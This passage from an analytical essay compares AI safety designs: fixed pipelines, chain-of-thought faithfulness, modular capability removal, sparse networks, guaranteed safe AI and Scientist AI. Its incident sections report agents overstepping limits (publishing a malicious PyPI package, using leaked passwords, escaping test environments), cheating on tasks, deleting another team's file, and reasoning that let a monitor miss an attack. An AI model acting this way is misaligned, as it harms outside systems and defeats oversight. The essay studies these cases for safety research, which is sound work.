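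How much performance a fixed pipeline gives up for safety depends on the task. Agentless, a fixed pipeline released in 2024, repaired more software faults on a standard test than any open-source agent available at the time. But agents now take on work that lasts many hours, in which the right next step depends on the result of the last one. A programmer can't specify those steps in advance, so a fixed pipeline would do such work badly or not at all.

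### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Text helps an inspector only if it reflects what the model computed. Researchers have mostly tested this on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step.

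Researchers usually add something to the question that sways the model's answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the bias favoured a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. In other tests, models made a mistake in a written step and then gave the right answer without correcting it, so some of the computation must have happened outside the written steps.

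Both models are several years old, and newer ones do better in some tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites less reassuring results. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models frequently relied on a hint without mentioning it, and Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

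The same review cites two 2025 studies in which a model's written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model could not do the task without it. This makes sense because a model that relies on written reasoning for a long calculation has to include the calculation in it, whereas a model that can answer an easy question immediately may write almost anything before answering.

If the second call in a scaffolded design receives only what the first call wrote, any information from the first call has to pass through that text. This is an advantage over a chain of thought inside a single call, but a model asked which files to look at could still leave out the one that matters and give a plausible reason. The inspector would see what the model passed on, but not why. *Lie to Me* describes evidence that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

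All these experiments study the text. None of them compares how often fixed pipelines and general agents cause harm when doing the same work, which is what a buyer or regulator would most want to know.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Written reasoning is slow because a model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some newer designs do part of the reasoning in hidden states, the lists of numbers a network passes between its layers. For example, a looped transformer sends these numbers through the same layers several times before producing the next token.

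Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) tested such a design, called LOTUS, in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. Earlier methods of hidden reasoning had performed worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. LOTUS matched written reasoning at three billion parameters and finished the reasoning phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. Its training ties each hidden position to a token of a written solution, so a reader might be able to recover some of the steps.

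Hidden reasoning doesn't have to leave such a trail. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which one visible token stands for many consecutive steps. If each token covered 50 steps, a calculation of 1,000 steps would leave only 20 tokens to read. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) offers a partial remedy by having the model mark where each stretch of hidden reasoning starts and ends. Researchers can then find the hidden steps and alter them to see whether the answer changes, though this takes much more work than reading a sentence.

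The reasoning of the most capable commercial models also seems to be getting harder to follow. Lindsey (2026), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Press reports attributed this kind of problem to a new architecture, but Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats claims about Astra's architecture as rumours.

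Hidden reasoning takes place inside a call, so the text passed between calls in a fixed pipeline would still be available to inspect. But if a model can do more in one call, developers have less reason to split the work across several, which leaves less text to inspect.

### What customers buy

Companies already spend heavily on scaffolding. But much of the code in the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined helps the model do more, without requiring a programmer to set the order of the steps.

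Customers want some restriction. The same agents have permission rules, and a company that lets an agent into its systems has good reason to stop it from deleting files. Developers also want readable logs so they can find out what went wrong. They have less commercial reason to build the stricter version, in which code chooses every step and the text carries everything the next step needs. That version takes more planning and handles fewer tasks, and developers who give up readable text can gain speed from hidden reasoning. So restriction and legibility might be the underexplored parts of the scaffolded design, rather than the scaffold itself.

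### Confining a capability to known parts

Better measurements exist for modular designs. Training normally adjusts parameters throughout the network after each batch of text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which parameters are adjusted.

In a version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), from *Beyond Data Filtering*, it works as follows:

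1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for a subject, such as biology.
2. When a text carries the label "biology", the software changes only the reserved part.
3. When a text is clearly about something else, the software switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, the software trains the whole network as usual.
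5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which removes most of the knowledge specific to biology.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists this work under capability removal, together with a broader research agenda called selective modularity.

Developers could instead delete the biology texts before training, but filters make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its targets, though more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Their own method is less affected by labelling errors, because once the reserved part of the model begins to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology texts also change mostly that part.

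Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general knowledge, it knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million for a model whose knowledge they had suppressed after training. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million, so the method matched strict filtering on this test.

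*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tests a GRAM model with 800 million parameters and removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. GRAM's results came close to those of five separate models trained on filtered data, which took five times as much computing power to train. GRAM needed at most 10% more active parameters in the layers that contain the modules.

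The researchers expressed their results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means that the model predicts virology texts as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. When only half the training data had labels, GRAM's average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is the skill of predicting English, so the ratio can overstate how much knowledge of a removed subject remains. For the same reason, we can't tell from the ratio whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

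GRAM's separation between kept and removed subjects grew as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They don't know whether the separation would hold in a frontier model or after later reinforcement learning. Their attacker had only about half a million tokens to restore a removed subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of it. Some dangerous knowledge also overlaps too much with useful knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

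A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests. It trains a core model without the restricted subjects, then adds a small adapter for each one. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when labels were missing.

These experiments mainly address misuse by people. A developer can collect and label texts about virology, but it is much harder to label the experiences that would teach an agent to pursue the wrong goal. Cloud and colleagues came closer to addressing that problem when they used gradient routing to separate the parts of a reinforcement learner responsible for different behaviours.

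### Networks with few connections

Gradient routing shows where a capability is but not how it works. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a network's workings readable. They trained small networks on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the strongest connections to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one connection in a thousand remained.

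The researchers then gave the networks 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it, known as a circuit. Circuits in the sparse networks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall performance. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later layer copies that information to the point where the quotation should close.

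Gao and colleagues' best evidence that they had understood a circuit was a successful prediction. One network estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and the same method caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability. Predictions like this could help people responsible for safety-critical systems find failures before they happen.

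*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the connections that remain in a weight-sparse transformer can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as ordinary networks of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of connections, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They explained three circuits in detail, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

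Sparse networks may be more useful for studying ordinary networks than for replacing them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to use the wrong mark. They suggest building sparse copies of narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. This would use an alternative design to help make the dominant one safer.

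### Ordinary networks may be more readable than they seemed

Sacrificing so much for readability makes sense only if ordinary networks aren't already readable. Many researchers came to doubt that these networks were readable, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

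In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

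Other studies support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons described a model as compactly as sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that researchers train to separate a model's activity into interpretable parts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron activates on two prompts with little in common, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributes the name John in both.

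A network can still be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are readable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in Goodfire's companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's "expert" layers, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Someone with a good description of each of those neurons could still be unable to follow how they work together to produce a single word.

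Practical tests have given mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for finding hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Neurons also helped show that most methods for removing knowledge after training seem to hide it instead, which supports separating it during training.

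If this work succeeds, general agents become easier to inspect and there is less reason to replace them, but it is too early to count on that. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that could help with safety within 18 months. The stated reasons include urgent problems with current models, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean the team is pessimistic about the original aim.

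### How the designs compare

Restricting what a model can do is the best-supported safety benefit of a scaffolded design, because the model can't take an action that the surrounding code doesn't allow. Legibility is a less certain benefit and depends on how much of the model's reasoning passes through the text. Making an agent safer in these ways can remove little of its value on routine tasks, but may remove most of it on open-ended work. Customers pay for permission rules and logs, but there is little sign that they would give up an agent's freedom to choose its next step to make it easier to inspect.

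Removable modules are the most promising modular design. Their measured drawbacks are small, and removing a module withstands attempts to restore what was removed about as well as filtering the training data does. The results come from models far smaller than today's best, and they show protection against misuse, not against an agent's own bad decisions. Private demand is plausible, since a developer could sell a full virology model to approved laboratories and a restricted one to everyone else. Anthropic provided computing power for GRAM's larger experiments, so at least one leading company is interested. But much of the benefit goes to people who buy neither version, and the GRAM researchers think frontier developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity.

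Sparse networks are the most readable of the three, but only for very simple tasks. Dung and Mai give a ban on AI beyond the 2010 level as an example of a safety measure too burdensome for most developers to accept, and most would probably also reject a hundredfold increase in computing costs. Hardly anyone would buy a sparse network to do ordinary work. The case for more research on them therefore depends on what researchers can learn from them about other networks.

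Combining designs could improve safety more than perfecting one. Dung and Mai point out that several imperfect protections make a system very safe if they fail under different conditions, but add almost no safety beyond that of a single protection if they fail together. A fixed pipeline can fail because harmful text looks innocent, while a removable module can fail because dangerous knowledge has leaked into the core. If each failed 10% of the time and the failures were independent, both would fail at once only 1% of the time.

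## Tests of verifiable and non-agentic designs

Fixed pipelines and removable modules make some kinds of harm harder to cause, but neither guarantees safety. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that is meant to do so. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a specification of what must and must not happen there, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification. Where certainty is out of reach, the verifier can instead prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

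### A proof about a water tank

For example, an AI system might control the pump for a village water tank. In the world model, each minute the pump adds 10 litres if it is on and nothing if it is off, and the villagers draw between 0 and 4 litres. The specification requires the tank to hold between 20 and 100 litres at the end of every minute.

Proving anything about the neural network itself would be difficult, so the engineers put a simple rule around it. The pump must be on when the tank holds less than 24 litres and off when it holds more than 90. In between, the AI decides. The verifier then checks each case, starting from any permitted level:

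1. Below 24 litres, the pump is on. The level rises by 6 to 10 litres, so it ends between 26 and 34.
2. From 24 to 90 litres, the AI can do either. The level falls by at most 4 litres or rises by at most 10, so it ends between 20 and 100.
3. Above 90 litres, the pump is off. The level can't rise, and it falls by at most 4 litres.

A tank that starts at a permitted level therefore always stays at one, however badly the AI chooses.

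But a burst pipe that drained 12 litres a minute would empty the tank even with the pump running. The proof would still be correct, because it assumes the pipes never burst. The specification has a similar gap, since a tank full of dirty water satisfies it. The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof takes the world model and the specification as given, so it can't show that the model matches the world or that the specification covers everything people care about.

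Engineers can make the model more cautious, but too much caution can make it impossible to prove any guarantee. If the model allowed for villagers drawing 15 litres every minute, no rule could keep the tank full with a 10-litre pump. A better remedy is an alarm that calls a person whenever the level changes in a way the model rules out. This works for a tank that takes several minutes to empty, but would be much less useful against a harm that was over in seconds.

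### Proofs have become cheap

Writing proofs now takes much less labour. Until recently, the labour required was reason enough to doubt that verifiable designs would spread. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the Lean language and proved the new code correct for every possible input. De Moura, who created Lean, notes that people had not expected this to be possible yet.

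Mathematics has changed just as quickly. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used one of the company's models to write a complete Lean proof of a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The proof relies only on the axioms of mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had fully formulated its results in Lean.

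People still have to do some of the checking. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a proof can contain a placeholder, which lets everything built on it pass, or a shortcut that leaves part of the checking to less trusted software. A program can search for both, but it can't determine whether the statement in Lean is the one the mathematician had in mind. If the statement is wrong, Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem without reporting an error.

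The same mistake is much more likely with an agent. The main requirement for a compression library can be stated in one sentence: decompressing a compressed file must return the original. The library's world model is almost empty because the library only handles files. An agent that runs a project for a week deals with colleagues, customers and websites. To prove that it will do no serious harm, someone would have to define serious harm and model how these people and systems might respond. AI can draft such definitions and models, but someone still has to judge whether they are right, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with that.

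### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Scientist AI requires no proof about each action. It relies on a predictor that estimates how likely an action is to do harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. With some invented numbers, the design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would work like this:

1. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data. One theory is that the patch is sound, and another is that it interferes with the backup system.
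2. The system weights each theory by how well it fits the evidence and how plausible it was beforehand. The first theory gets a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1.
3. The inference machine works out what each theory implies. The chance of losing data is 0.1% under the first and 40% under the second. The weighted average is about 4.1%.
4. Ordinary code compares this figure with a limit that people have set. If the limit is 1%, the code blocks the patch.

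The design represents its uncertainty explicitly because a system that relied only on the most likely theory would report a risk of 0.1% and let the patch through.

The predictor must also have no goals of its own, or its estimates might serve them. Bengio and colleagues think today's models can pick up goals both by imitating people's writing, which is full of goals, and by being rewarded in training for the results of their outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule to prevent each.

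Under the first rule, if a website states that a drug is harmless, the training data records only that the website made this claim. The predictor separately assigns a probability to the drug being harmless. It therefore learns to explain what people write instead of continuing it. This should also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI will read, because the predictor would treat the instructions as something somebody wrote.

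The second rule is that training must never reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The developers train it on a fixed set of data and can't choose between two versions by checking which did better in use. The predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't favour any answer because of its effects.

Some predictions affect whether they come true. A forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a forecast of calm can help prevent one, so either may prove accurate if released. In these cases, separate code selects which forecast to release, using written criteria that people can inspect.

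### What the safety theorem leaves open

Even with both rules, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the risk of some specified harm above a chosen limit. They prove that the probability of ending up with one is at most

C × R

When all possible predictors are grouped by the size of their training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

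The proof takes only a few lines, but it is hard to show that R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training gives no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. They illustrate R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

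The number is only an illustration, and it is so small almost entirely because the calculation assumes the mistakes are independent, which the theorem does not. One systematic error, such as underrating harm that builds up slowly, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a thousand had that error, R would be about one in a thousand. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would disprove a claim that R is small, but a failed search would not prove it.

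The objection to guaranteed safe AI applies here too. The theorem compares the predictor with the best conclusion anyone could draw from the data, so both can miss a hazard that has left no trace in the data. People also have to specify the harm, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call very difficult and leave unresolved. Limiting the risk from each answer also doesn't necessarily limit the total risk. If each answer raised the odds of a harm by 1%, a thousand answers could multiply the odds by about 21,000. A real system would need a limit on its total risk as well.

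The network might also use information that never appears in its explanations, a weakness researchers have already found in the written reasoning of current models. In Scientist AI, each step of an explanation has its own probability, and training penalises steps that don't fit together. That should make a false explanation harder to sustain, but Bengio and colleagues accept that it solves only part of the problem.

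### What LawZero has measured

LawZero does not appear to have published a test of a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It lists what a system for relabelling the data must do but does not give a finished method.

The main experiment on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while they processed a particular sentence, then asked the models to identify that sentence. The models often did so with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances only in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That could be a reason to distrust how today's models behave in training, but the experiment did not test whether LawZero's alternative design works.

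This may change soon. LawZero (2026) describes computing power donated by Nvidia as essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. LawZero (2026) has since announced that Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Critics of non-agentic designs argue that customers want AI that does work for them, and that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could write code that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to identify the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and repeats the process.

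Bengio and colleagues accept this and state that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. They reply that the agent's goal would then be written in code that people can read, and that the predictor would check each action for harm. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have goals that nobody wrote down. They also argue that some valuable work, such as designing a good experiment, needs only predictions and not an agent of this kind.

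This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, but it does little about people who choose a harmful goal or remove the guardrail to make their product faster. Searching for a plan that works can also turn up harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly approves. If it wrongly approved one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors were independent, code that tried 1,000 harmful plans would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to later research.

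The guardrail also depends on inaction being safe. Leaving an email unsent or a patch uninstalled is usually safe, but a system that is steering a vehicle can't safely stop responding.

### Agents that broke into real systems

Critics of agents gained much stronger evidence in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

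The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. To get an email address, the model needed a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. After this failed, it found a free email service and used it to open an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It then published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described these events as a simulation.

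Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but changed its assessment after rerunning parts of the transcript with different evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do harm and mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but continued in most reruns.

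A configuration mistake can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a British government test that had deliberately given it access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

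In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio treats the year's incidents as misalignment and describes agents that tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. Anthropic found neither behaviour in its four cases, where each model worked alone on its assigned task. The models caused harm by pursuing their tasks recklessly, which is still a reason not to let such systems choose their own next step.

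In a simulated version of the PyPI case, however, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A 30% rate is still alarming, and the rate in real systems could be quite different, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the test was simulated. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning behind the worst incident, though it could not find a single cause. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the four cases.

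### A wide spread among agents of one design

Agents built on the general-agent design differ widely in how badly they behave, which suggests that the design isn't the main cause of bad behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

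Gray Swan's figures also differ between two of Google's newer models, at 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. All these systems are large neural networks that act as general agents, so the gap must come mostly from other differences, such as how developers trained them and which behaviour they rewarded.

Instructions alone can also greatly reduce cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity problems and found that strict warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still cheated under the strictest warning, and the warnings increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

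These results weaken the claim that safety depends on changing the design. On Gray Swan's test, bringing the worst agent up to the standard of the best would cut its cheating rate by 62 percentage points, while replacing the best agent with a design that never cheated would cut the rate by 0.8 points. An alternative therefore has to beat the best agents, not just the average one, at a price customers will accept. In Gans's model, research that makes the leading design less harmful strengthens the case for staying with it. Developers seem able to do such research.

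The spread doesn't show that agents are safe enough. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, a million runs would include 8,000 cases. The scenarios test ordinary shortcuts, and a low rate of those may not predict what a more capable agent would do with a chance to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic got no warning about Mythos 5 from its own pre-release tests. Some cheating may also go unnoticed, so UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, treats its own measurements of cheating as lower bounds.

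Gray Swan also didn't test any alternative designs. A predictor without file access can't delete files, and no training method makes an agent with file access equally harmless. Whether that advantage is worth having depends on how much of the agent's work the customer can do without.

### Verdict on the two designs

Verifiable designs are ready for use wherever people can state the requirement precisely. They are equally useful for software that agents write and software that confines the agents. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. A mechanical check for an internet connection might have prevented all four, but a proof about the agents would have been worthless if it assumed there was no connection. Companies have good reason to pay for correct software, so this work probably won't be neglected. Better specifications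 of harm to outsiders are more likely to be neglected, because they are harder to write and fewer customers will pay for them. Useful proofs about an agent's general behaviour are still a long way off.

The argument for non-agentic designs is plausible, but there are almost no test results. A predictor that takes no actions is safer than an agent in an obvious way, but it does less. Nobody has shown that Scientist AI would be more accurate or honest than an ordinary language model restricted to answering questions.

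Scientist AI's best prospect is as a guardrail, where it would have to outperform existing monitors. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another of its monitors, which reads the agent's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Scientist AI should handle such cases well, since it would treat "this is a simulation" as the agent's claim and separately estimate whether it was true. LawZero could test this on the transcript Anthropic has published. Until someone runs such a test, the case for more research on non-agentic designs rests on how valuable a success would be, and there is no evidence yet that these designs are safer with acceptable trade-offs.

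## What ties AI research to its present designs, and what loosens the tie

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan, while companies keep releasing new agents. Path dependence may be part of the reason. Researchers' existing chips, tools, skills, data and safety methods may improve agents more than they improve any other design. But some alternative designs depend on the same resources, so whether each resource favors agents has to be checked separately.

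### Chips and the software that runs them

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out this way at first. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but training a network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly. In the 2000s researchers found that graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, could do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another project did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

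Neural networks then became the winners. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers favour calculations that they expect to stay common. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on other hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly cautions that the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, fits GPUs well, but that this doesn't prove its rivals were better.

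Chipmakers have since tailored chips more closely to the transformer. Transformers rely on attention, a step that weighs earlier words when predicting the next one and requires exponentials as well as multiplications. Exponentials had become a bottleneck on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), Nvidia doubled the speed of exponentials for key attention instructions in the next version, and reports a two- to fourfold increase for its Rubin chips.

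This matters little for most of the alternative designs, which also use neural networks and so benefit from better chips. Weight-sparse networks are an exception. Hooker noted in 2020 that chips could not take advantage of removing scattered connections from a network, and expected the next few generations of chips to fix this. OpenAI's sparse networks of 2025 still needed extra computing power, and the chips may be part of the reason.

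*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) considers immature software the largest practical barrier for other kinds of chip. AI is starting to lower that barrier. In *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025) had language models write the basic operations that Meta's own chip needs to run standard AI software. The models produced working code for 481 of 568 operations, and one pass over the whole set takes a few hours. The researchers aimed for correct rather than fast code, so engineers would still have to tune it for speed. Meta's system is a scaffolded design, in which ordinary code controls when the system writes, checks, compiles and tests. Hammond and colleagues found this easier to run at scale than an agent that chooses its own tools.

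### Tools, training recipes and benchmarks

Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes how a team replaced most of the attention layers in its open language model, Olmo, with recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text. This roughly doubled the efficiency of the first stage of training. But when the team applied its usual recipe for the later stages, the new model improved on knowledge but got worse at long reasoning. The team's best guess was that the training examples, which came from stronger "teacher" models, suited the old design better.

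The software for running the model was also immature. The settings that kept its results accurate slowed it down so much that reinforcement learning took more computing power than it had for the old model. Interconnects expected programmers to need another three to six months to fix this. That is short, but several large developers were already using similar networks and wanted the fix, and the delay could be much longer for a design with few users.

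Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that shared tools and benchmarks build momentum behind language models and narrow the search for alternatives. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) similarly predicts that agent frameworks, training data, benchmarks and engineering habits will reinforce one another. Neither measures the effect. Benchmarks also don't always favour the dominant design. Agentless became known for its results on a standard test of software repair because systems were scored only on successful repairs, not on how they produced them, so it got no credit for having steps that a person can inspect.

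### Skills and product data

Skills once tied AI to designs based on logical rules. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI usually had to master Lisp or Prolog, programming languages that suited such rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Today, many researchers change subject. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, found 918,862 moves between subfields of computer science from 1990 to 2025, and 54% of them ended in AI. Mid-career researchers were the most likely to move into AI. The 54% is less striking given that AI's share of computer science papers had passed 55% by 2025, and it doesn't show which AI design the newcomers worked on. But it suggests that a lack of training doesn't keep people out of a subject that attracts them, at least before late in their careers.

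Data from products could be a stronger tie. A company whose agents perform millions of tasks can see where they fail and train the next version accordingly. Those records would be less useful for improving a fixed pipeline. Scientist AI would give up much of this feedback because its design bars developers from rewarding the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This disadvantage comes from the safety restriction rather than path dependence, since it would remain even if Scientist AI were the leading design.

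Outsiders can't easily judge how much product data helps agents, but a company may not need much of it for safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After being trained on about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, the early version scored 65% on a test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training.

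### Safety methods made for language models

Much safety research studies the systems that companies already sell. Several of the OpenAI safety papers that Arb Research lists for 2025 are about how language models behave, including one on how reasoning can make them safer. The main study by Chen and colleagues covers ten failures, including flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document, and all the tests were written for language models. This priority is sensible because these are the systems that can do harm now.

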